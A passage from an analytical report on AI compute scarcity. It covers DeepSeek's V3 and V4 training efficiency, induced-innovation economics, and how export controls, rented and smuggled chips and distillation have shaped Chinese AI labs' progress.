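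Heim and Huang concluded that V3's reported costs were "not unprecedented given historical algorithmic efficiency trends". They gave no calculation, and leading American companies publish too little about their training runs for anyone to do a proper one. V3 may well have been somewhat ahead of the trend, but by much less than the comparison with Llama suggests.

Efficiency helps large developers as well as small ones. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so rivals with far more chips could adopt them. V3 is much better evidence of catch-up progress than of frontier progress.

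### What V3.2 and V4 still lacked

DeepSeek kept V3's size for a year while improving its training. By December 2025 it had developed V3.2, which it described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests. Part of the improvement came from more computing, because DeepSeek used more than 10% as much for post-training as for pre-training, up from about 0.2% for V3.

DeepSeek also listed where V3.2 fell short of the best closed models, such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. V3.2 had less world knowledge, which DeepSeek attributed to "fewer total training FLOPs" and planned to address with more pre-training compute. It often needed more tokens to match the quality of Gemini's answers, which offset some of the computing saved in training. It was also worse at complex tasks.

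DeepSeek did this with V4, which comes in a large version, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. The sizes below are from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the earlier V3 report. The last column is active parameters times training tokens, a rough measure of training compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Training tokens | Rough compute (V3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 11 |
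| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3 |

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much compute as V3. If each chip-hour did as much work as in the V3 run, V4-Pro would have needed about 8 million H800-hours for pre-training, or $16 million at the same rental price. Llama's 30.84 million hours would cost about $62 million at that price.

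V4-Flash is a better test of DeepSeek's methods, because it took about a quarter less compute than V3. In DeepSeek's comparison of the two models before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests. It did clearly worse on some of the others, such as BigCodeBench, a programming test, where it scored 56.8 and V3.2 scored 63.9. Still, better methods and data gave DeepSeek a stronger model overall for less training compute.

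The results for factual knowledge were different. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, raw V3.2 answered 28.3% correctly and raw V4-Flash 30.1%, while the much larger V4-Pro reached 55.2%. DeepSeek expected the larger model to do better, since a model with more parameters can retain more of its training data. On reasoning, V4-Flash nearly matched V4-Pro when DeepSeek let it think for longer. In its strongest setting, it scored 94.8% on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, against 95.2% for V4-Pro.

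If other developers' models behave the same way, better algorithms would make up for missing training compute unevenly in a bust. Reasoning would suffer less than knowledge, though some of the reasoning would depend on using more compute for each answer. DeepSeek has also reduced the compute needed per token. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and needs 10% as much memory for keys and values.

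DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was still three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning, based on how its scores compared with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real gap may be larger because American companies keep some of their best capabilities private, a point Heim and Huang made about earlier models.

### The plan to train V5 on Huawei chips

DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to several industry sources who spoke to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the chip as the Ascend 950. Until now DeepSeek has used Huawei's chips mainly to run finished models.

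Running a finished model is much easier than pre-training one, which keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Post-training falls between the two in difficulty. According to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), the team used about 1,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro. This is encouraging for DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether Huawei's chips can handle the much longer pre-training stage.

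DeepSeek has already adapted some of its software. For V4, it split the experts into small groups so that a chip can start computing on one group while the data for the next is still arriving. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times faster, and it worked on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek's engineers also calculated how fast the links between chips need to be. Each of V4-Pro's experts does 6,144 operations for every byte that travels to it and back, so a link carrying one gigabyte a second can keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. The engineers wrote that faster links bring diminishing returns beyond that point, and they advised chip makers to aim for this balance. DeepSeek, which began with chips whose links had been deliberately slowed, can use this figure when choosing its next chips.

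Better software will not remove the need for a lot of chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, citing The Information, reports that Liang called domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets. Huawei should deliver them between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters. Chinese media calculate that this requires 50–60 trillion tokens and the computing power of about 30,000 H100s, equivalent to about 30,000 Ascend 950-series chips or 60,000 Ascend 910Cs. Even the lower number is about 15 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek plans to build a model with 8 trillion parameters, 12 times the size of V3.

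## Does scarcity make researchers work on efficiency?

Scarcity seems to push research towards efficiency, but in other industries the effect was moderate and often faded within a few years. An AI bust would also cut research budgets. Developers with plenty of chips look for efficiency too, because every saving lets them train a stronger model for the same money, so it is unclear how much the shortage of chips drove DeepSeek's engineers to work so hard on efficiency.

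### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, a labour-saving machine saves its buyer more money, so inventors have more reason to design one. Economists call this induced innovation, and it is part of a broader theory of what steers invention, called directed technical change.

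Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, described two opposing influences on invention. The price effect favours inventions that make better use of a scarce input, because that input is expensive. The market size effect favours inventions for an abundant input, because people can apply them to more of it. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

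Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer rents 100,000 chips at $20,000 each a year, for a total of $2 billion. A method that saves 10% of its compute is worth $200 million a year. Then a shortage halves the number of chips it can rent. If developers can't do without chips, the rent might triple, raising the bill to $3 billion and the method's value to $300 million. If they can easily get by with fewer, the rent might rise by only half, lowering the bill to $1.5 billion and the method's value to $150 million. So a shortage makes this research more valuable only if chips are hard to replace. They probably are in AI training, because nothing else can do the arithmetic.

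### Energy prices and patents

Economists have tested the theory most thoroughly on energy. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period with two oil crises, to see whether inventors applied for more patents on 11 energy technologies when energy prices rose. The technologies included solar power and the reuse of waste heat from factories.

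Popp dated each patent by its application, because inventors tend to apply early in their research. He measured each technology's share of all American applications, so that a change in patent law wouldn't look like an effect of energy prices. Because inventors also do better when they have good earlier work to build on, he estimated how useful the existing knowledge was from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

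Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, estimates a long-run elasticity of 0.354, which means that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised energy's share of patents by about 3.5%, and a doubling would raise it by about 28%. More than half of the effect came within five years. Patenting rose much faster than average in some fields, such as solar energy, where applications went from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

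Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that research in a field gets harder as inventors use up the better opportunities, and he found that later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents. In a 1999 draft of the study, changes in the productivity of research moved energy patenting by about 6.8% in an average year, compared with 3.4% for changes in energy prices. He expected any burst of patents set off by a new policy, such as a carbon tax, to be short-lived.

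The draft also suggests that part of the first wave wasn't new. Patents on new energy sources responded to prices almost at once, probably because inventors already had workable ideas that high prices made worth selling. Popp's related work on 13 energy-intensive industries found that new inventions accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use after prices changed. The rest came from companies adjusting how much energy they used with their existing technology.

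Other researchers have found effects of a similar size. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that a 10% rise in energy prices led to 3.4% more green inventions and raised the ratio of green inventions to others by 4.8%. If both estimates are right, the number of other inventions fell by about 1%, so some of the green ones probably came at the expense of other research.

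Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products instead of patents. Better technology halved the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner and cut the cost of water heating by about a fifth. But the overall rate of innovation in these products seemed unrelated to energy prices. Prices mainly affected which kinds of improvement manufacturers made and which models they offered.

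### Frey's case for a bust

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey applied the theory to AI in a December 2025 New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Course correction*. He argued that a deflating bubble may be what the industry needs, because companies short of funding will have to build models that do more with fewer chips and less power.

His best example comes from farming. In 1927 the Mississippi flooded the cotton country of the American South, and in some counties up to four-fifths of families left. Landlords who had relied on cheap labour turned to tractors and other machines, which spread faster there than in neighbouring counties. This is good evidence because the neighbouring counties grew similar crops and could buy the same machines. But the landlords were short of workers and could still pay for tractors, whereas developers in an AI bust would be short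 of money. The tractor also already existed, so the flood sped up its adoption and didn't lead to a new invention.

Frey also points to the 1970s, when expensive oil led to better engines and better-insulated homes. But energy research had generous public support then. Popp notes that US government support for it peaked under President Carter, in the same years that patenting began to fall. AI developers could not count on similar support in a bust unless governments stepped in.

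Like the columnist for The Indian Express, Frey credits the AI slump that followed the 1980s with turning researchers towards models that learn from examples. The slump may well have helped, but it is a poor example of saving compute because neural networks eventually used far more of it than the old rule-based programs. Frey hopes for a similar change of direction now, towards AI that keeps learning while people use it. That could matter more than any efficiency gain, but nobody can say how fast it would improve AI.

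His last example is DeepSeek, which he says has worked around American export constraints since 2018. The date is wrong, since neither DeepSeek nor the chip restrictions existed then. His more general point, that plenty can make developers careless, has some support. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and chose not to use a mixture of experts when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's situation looks a bit like that of the landlords before the flood, and a shortage might have pushed it to adopt the better method sooner.

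That sort of gain happens only once, however. A developer that has fallen behind can save a lot by adopting methods others already use, but after that it has to find new ones itself.

### A larger share of a smaller total

Popp measured energy's share of all patents, so his result shows the direction of research but not the total amount. A field's share can grow while the total shrinks, and the total was shrinking for much of his period. Successful patent applications by American inventors fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985. Economists disagree about whether research had become harder or inventors had become less willing to patent, and energy prices may have had little to do with the decline.

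The same could happen to AI research in a bust. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and 30 of them work on efficiency. If a bust cuts the staff to 60, the laboratory has to raise the share working on efficiency from 30% to 50% to keep 30 people on it. With Popp's elasticity, the price of compute would have to rise more than fourfold to cause such a shift. The elasticity for AI could be very different. A laboratory might also protect its researchers and cut its chip orders first, in which case the number working on efficiency would fall much less.

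A bust might not raise the price of compute. Export controls make chips scarce for Chinese developers who have the money to buy them. In a bust, developers buy fewer chips because they have less money, and data centre owners would probably have to lower their rents to find customers. If the rent in the earlier example fell by half, the developer's bill for the same 100,000 chips would fall to $1 billion, and the 10% saving would be worth $100 million instead of $200 million. By Hicks's reasoning, cheaper chips would give the developer less reason to economise on them.

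Frey could reply that a developer short of cash cares about more than market rents. If it can't raise money for a bigger training run, a better method may be the only way left to improve its models. That seems right, and it's the best reason to expect some shift towards efficiency. But the developer also has less money to pay researchers and rent chips for their experiments.

### Why rich laboratories want efficiency too

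Developers with plenty of chips also seem to work on efficiency, which weakens the case that scarcity drives it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly finds methods that reduce the compute needed for a given result. Most give a gain of about 1.2 times, some about 2 times, and a few about 10 times. A company that found one twofold gain and four of the small ones in a year would need about a quarter as much compute for the same result, as long as the gains didn't overlap.

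Amodei argues that a stronger model is worth so much that companies put every saving into training one. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company that was going to spend $100 million still spends at least that much and trains a better model, rather than training the planned one for $50 million. He says efficiency gains therefore lead companies to "spend more, not less" on training, limited only by their finances.

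Amodei is not a neutral source. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, which are easier to defend if the shortage didn't make DeepSeek more inventive. Outsiders also can't check the gains he describes. But his account fits the measured trends, since the compute needed for a given capability fell quickly during years when the leading developers had more chips than ever.

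Better methods cut the cost of training while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. In an essay published soon after DeepSeek's success, Epoch AI used this record to argue that better algorithms raise spending. It reasoned that better methods make large training runs more rewarding, and that cheaper AI can take over work that people or other products now do, so customers buy more of it.

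The Jevons paradox, which many people had cited, is the idea that using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. The essay doesn't treat this as a law of economics, because the effect varies a great deal between markets. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money. AI will keep attracting more spending only if there are valuable new things for it to do.

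The cost of ordinary computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and it kept falling after the dot-com crash. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000. After the crash, it shrank as a share of the economy but still grew modestly in absolute terms. So an investment slump doesn't have to end efficiency gains, although in this case spending slowed rather than collapsed.

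Spending during the boom may have paid for the research that produced better methods, or better methods may have attracted the spending. Probably both happened, but the record from those years can't establish cause. It does show that developers work on efficiency without a shortage, so a shortage has less room to increase that work. Amodei's limit, a company's finances, would tighten in a bust. Companies would still want the efficiency gains, but they could no longer spend more whenever a better method came along.

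### Who benefits from a more efficient method

A more efficient method helps developers with few chips and developers with many in different ways. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) distinguished an access effect from a performance effect for methods that need less data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the same distinction to compute.

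The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, which produces catch-up progress. For example, training a program to label ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, thanks to better methods and cheaper chips. The performance effect is that a developer gets a better model for the same money, which can produce frontier progress.

If a leading developer has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a new method doubles efficiency for both, the follower can train a model that used to take 20 units and the leader one that used to take 200. The leader still has ten times the effective compute. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect leaders to keep reaching new capabilities first. The gap closes only where extra performance stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which were already over 99% accurate in the early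 2000s.

In the model by Pilz and colleagues, the leading developers would still get better AI systems each year if spending on compute stayed level and methods kept improving. But the model simply assumes that efficiency rises over time. Pilz and colleagues also note that the big spenders often find new methods first because they can hire large teams of top researchers, and a bust would threaten those teams.

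According to the Epoch essay, distillation mostly widens access to existing capabilities, while DeepSeek's main innovations in V3, including its way of compressing keys and values, should also improve the very largest models. So a shortage can lead to methods that help the frontier, but it probably leads more often to methods that help with small budgets, because those are the budgets the inventors have.

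### Where efficiency methods come from

Both rich and poor groups have invented important efficiency methods. Google researchers designed the transformer, developed the modern form of the mixture of experts and helped popularise distillation. Microsoft researchers developed LoRA, which adapts a finished model with fewer resources by training only a small add-on. University groups have made major contributions with far fewer chips. FlashAttention, which came largely out of Stanford, speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory, and large developers now use it. University of Washington researchers developed QLoRA, which can adapt a model with 65 billion parameters on a single chip.

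These are well-known examples, not a fair sample. They are weak evidence that people with few chips work on the problems that a shortage of chips causes, such as running out of memory, as Hicks would have expected. Nobody seems to have counted efficiency methods by their inventors' resources. A count of published methods would miss much of the rich laboratories' work, because leading companies, unlike university groups, have good reasons to keep new methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023.

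The most direct test so far is a study of Chinese research after the export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted online from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving compute, such as shrinking models, using less memory and training more efficiently. For each topic, it compared the gap between the number of Chinese and American papers with the gap in the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls.

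The gap moved in China's favour in several topics, including compression, ways to adapt models with little computing power, and running models faster or on small devices. This is what the scarcity theory predicts, but the evidence has serious problems. The comparison uses the number of papers without dividing by each country's total output, which grew much faster in China. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them about efficiency. If one doubles its output and keeps the same mix of topics, it will publish 100 more efficiency papers than the other, even though its researchers are no more interested in efficiency than before.

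The data also begin in 2022, so they cover only a few months before the controls and can't show whether the trend was already under way. Most of the growing topics that Jin and colleagues name are about adapting and running finished models. Such work frees chips for other uses and matters a lot to companies with many users, but it bears less on whether a shortage leads to ways of training a frontier model with less compute.

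### Separating scarcity from the ordinary trend

A better version of this test would compare the share of each country's papers that are about efficient training, starting several years earlier. If the shortage caused the shift, that share should have grown more in China than in the United States after October 2022. If it grew by similar amounts in both countries, the growing cost of AI everywhere would be a more likely explanation.

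If scarcity makes a laboratory more inventive, its models should also beat the general trend in efficiency. Amodei estimated that ordinary progress would have made models three to four times cheaper to train in the year or so before V3, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models, and he thought DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". His comparison relies on private figures for Anthropic's costs, but Heim and Huang also found nothing unprecedented in V3's reported costs.

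A shortage should lead researchers to find ways around that shortage. But much of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with problems that American developers share, and its largest saving, from its mixture-of-experts design, didn't depend on having restricted chips.

Comparing Chinese laboratories with each other would also help. If the shortage led to the new methods, the laboratories with the fewest chips should have found the most, at least for their size. If having chips for experiments matters more, the methods should have come from laboratories that had built up large stocks before the rules tightened. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek was one of these, because its efficiency may owe a lot to the 10,000 A100s it had before the controls.

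## What has the chip shortage done to Chinese AI laboratories?

The chip shortage has slowed research at Chinese AI laboratories, but in late 2026 their best models were only about six months behind the best American ones. Their progress is the nearest thing to a real test of how AI advances when computing power is scarce. The test is imperfect because China's computing power grew throughout the shortage, much of it came from rented or smuggled American chips, and Chinese developers may have learned a lot from American models.

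### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American AI by how many months earlier American models first reached the scores of China's best models. Across dozens of tests, the gap was about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026.

Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in September Mozilla estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

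The gap between American and Chinese models varies from test to test. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The gap looks much wider on the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the difference comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, such as one for how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. A joint American and British assessment also found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

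The gap between Chinese and American models was about as large in late 2026 as it had been for some time, so both must have improved at roughly the same pace. At first sight, this is strong evidence that good methods can substitute for chips.

### A steady gap and growing compute

A laboratory with far fewer chips than its rival can still improve as fast, as long as its supply of chips grows as fast. Suppose a leader trains its best model with 160 units of compute and a follower uses 10. If their methods are equally good and both increase their compute fivefold in a year, they will use 800 and 50 units. The follower still has one-sixteenth of the leader's compute, but both have gained the same number of doublings, and the gap in months stays the same. An investment bust would be different because it would reduce the growth in compute.

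China's compute kept growing. Researchers count it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the figure at 4.6 million in October and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on its study. Some of the rise since April may come from different counting methods.

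The largest companies, at least, were not short of money either. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan. After an investment bust, money would instead be scarcer than chips.

The size of China's disadvantage is harder to establish. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute, which would put them about 13 months ahead if Chinese developers learned nothing from American models. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and a developer with a sixteenth of the compute is just under 13 months behind.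 At the same rate, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to only a fourfold difference in effective compute. Chinese laboratories would then be performing as if they had about four times as much compute as they do.

But the 16-fold figure may be too high. ChinaTalk's April estimate gave China about an eighth of the world's AI compute, so all other countries together have only seven times as much. Capital spending differs by a similar ratio. Goldman Sachs projected that the big American companies would spend $764 billion in 2026 and China's would spend $102 billion. With a sevenfold difference, the expected lag is about nine months, and Chinese laboratories are doing less than twice as well as expected. The Institute for Progress may be right about training compute and ChinaTalk about total compute. Either way, some of the unexplained advantage comes from following laboratories that are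 ahead.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Export controls have cut China off from American chips much less than the rules suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting chips in foreign data centres over the internet, and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of China's total compute suggests. ChinaTalk's November 2026 article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented through remote access provide a fifth of China's total compute but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips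 in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute at the time and comparable to xAI's. Trade records give some support for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

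| Estimate | Date | China's total, in H100 equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | – | – | About a third |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Over a third | – |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | – | A fifth | – |

The estimates differ a lot, and ChinaTalk changed its figure for renting when it built a new model. But they all indicate that a large part of China's progress relied on American hardware, some of it as good as anything American developers had. That progress therefore doesn't show what Chinese laboratories would have achieved with only the chips that the rules allowed them to buy.

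### Learning from American models

American developers also accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, which means training on those models' answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that this explains their gains. Moonshot's accusers say it used distillation and trained partly on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

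The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap it would otherwise expect. It reaches this estimate indirectly, by attributing the difference between the expected and measured gaps to distillation. But the gap could also be narrower because Chinese laboratories can read published research and already know that a capability is reachable, and because American companies need chips to serve far more users. If the difference in compute is closer to sevenfold than sixteenfold, there is much less for distillation to explain.

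Better evidence may come from American efforts to prevent distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers now hide more of the reasoning their models produce before answering, which is especially useful for training other models. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much distillation mattered, because new limits on renting chips came within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

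If American models stopped improving after an investment bust, a Chinese laboratory six months behind could keep catching up for a while, but once it matched them it would have nothing left to copy. To go further, it would have to discover new methods and pay for larger training runs itself. The steady progress of Chinese laboratories since 2025 therefore depended partly on American companies spending more and more on the models the laboratories were following.

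### What the shortage does to research

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal, for a November article republished by Hindustan Times, that research, especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. The article doesn't give the length of the delays, but the engineers described them as having happened before the latest rules could have had much effect.

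Customers have felt the shortage too. In mid-November, DeepSeek limited how long a document its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter said the company was moving compute to training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the updated model. Tencent said in 2025 that the shortage was holding back its cloud business because it was keeping chips for its own work.

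Developers in a bust could likewise protect research for a time by serving their customers worse, but they would then earn less money to pay for that research. China's leading AI companies have little revenue to spare. The top six together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

Chinese developers have also turned to cheaper ways of improving their models. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that competition is moving from the number of parameters to cost, post-training and making models run on Chinese chips. Z.ai, for example, built GLM 5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, which let it skip the most expensive stage of training. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency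 both to limited compute and capital and to the government's priorities, which include getting AI into wide use.

In November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company's computing efficiency in training and running models was rising quickly every year, and that it had trained its latest model, Hy4, very efficiently. In the same remarks, reported in TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), he said that limits on compute would inevitably affect training and that the next version might take longer. He evidently didn't expect efficiency to make up for the missing chips, at least in the short term.

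### The American rules of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released a rule on renting computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect four days later. BIS (2026) wrote that the aim was to stop companies from getting round limits on chip sales by using data centres in other countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese-owned companies access to a large amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one count towards a single limit, so an operator can't avoid the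 rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

A laboratory could still train a fairly good model below this limit. On 760 chips, repeating the DeepSeek-V3 run would take about 153 days, but repeating the V4-Pro run would take more than 14 months. It could rent enough chips to reproduce an older model, but could hardly keep up with the frontier this way.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. The rule can also cover chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

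The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one.

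If the government does enforce the rule, ChinaTalk expects it to add about six months to America's lead in compute. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million through remote access. Without those, China would have 6 million, about 1.3 times its October total instead of 1.9 times. That slower growth would match the mildest of the three sizes of bust. Training the most advanced models would suffer more at first, because losing all rented chips would cut the compute suitable for it by about a third.

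### Delays at Tencent and Alibaba

Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). He didn't say how long it would delay the next Hunyuan model. Tencent was much less worried about its existing models. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said its more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, so he expected little harm to cloud revenue.

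Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect next year's products and services, but that it was too early to know how it would affect the Qwen models. He thought 2027 and 2028 might be the two tightest years for compute in China, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. Alibaba might reduce its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity.

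Wu is relying on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, and said that Alibaba was already using them to train the next Qwen model. Reports of the same call differ on when the chips can support training at the very largest scale. Ganglani quotes him as saying that the current chips already can, while Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expected this by the first quarter of 2027. Production will increase only in 2027 and 2028.

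Both men were speaking to investors and had reason to play down the damage, so their admissions of trouble are more credible than their reassurances. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases too. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity because they still have the chips that Chinese customers used to rent.

### Chinese chips and struggling start-ups

Some people in the industry expect the rule to help China eventually. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, said it could speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, and the Shanghai investor Bob Chen called it "a huge boost" to companies' determination to switch. But Chen also said that chip limits combined with defences against distillation were a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

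Most of this optimism is about making more chips rather than needing fewer. It also depends on Chinese factories that cannot yet meet demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to Feith, who testified to Congress in June, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The Chinese company CXMT has started making the fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of that memory is usable. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise partly because fewer foreign chips arrive.

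Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficient algorithms and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". He thinks DeepSeek's engineering is impressive but suits a company that follows others and sells to customers who care about price. The record so far fits his view, since no Chinese laboratory has used efficient algorithms to overtake the leaders for long.

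Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said the chip shortage had barely affected companies that build products on existing models, because very few of them train their own models and those that do don't need very powerful chips. An investment bust would probably have little effect on them too.

Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are in a much worse position than Tencent and Alibaba. The large companies have profitable businesses, first claim on the best Chinese chips and, reportedly, big stockpiles of Nvidia's. The start-ups lose money and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, said that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". If they stall, they may not be able to raise the money for the compute they need to train new models. Todd's reader worried about this kind of downward loop after an AI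 bust, so the start-ups' situation is closer to a bust than Tencent's or Alibaba's.

Chinese laboratories could also lose the people who find better methods. A Shanghai investor warned that engineers without chips might change jobs or leave China. In a worldwide bust, they would have fewer laboratories to move to, and some might leave AI research.

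## Do the gains continue when computing stops growing?

Algorithms would probably keep improving if developers' computing stopped growing, but more slowly than the measured yearly rates suggest. Several of the biggest gains of the past decade came from methods that save more compute the larger the training run is. Developers adopted those methods and then made their runs much larger, so some of the measured progress may come from a few older ideas saving more compute, not from new ones. The experience of the Chinese laboratories doesn't show how much, because their computing kept growing through the shortage.

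### A gain that depends on scale

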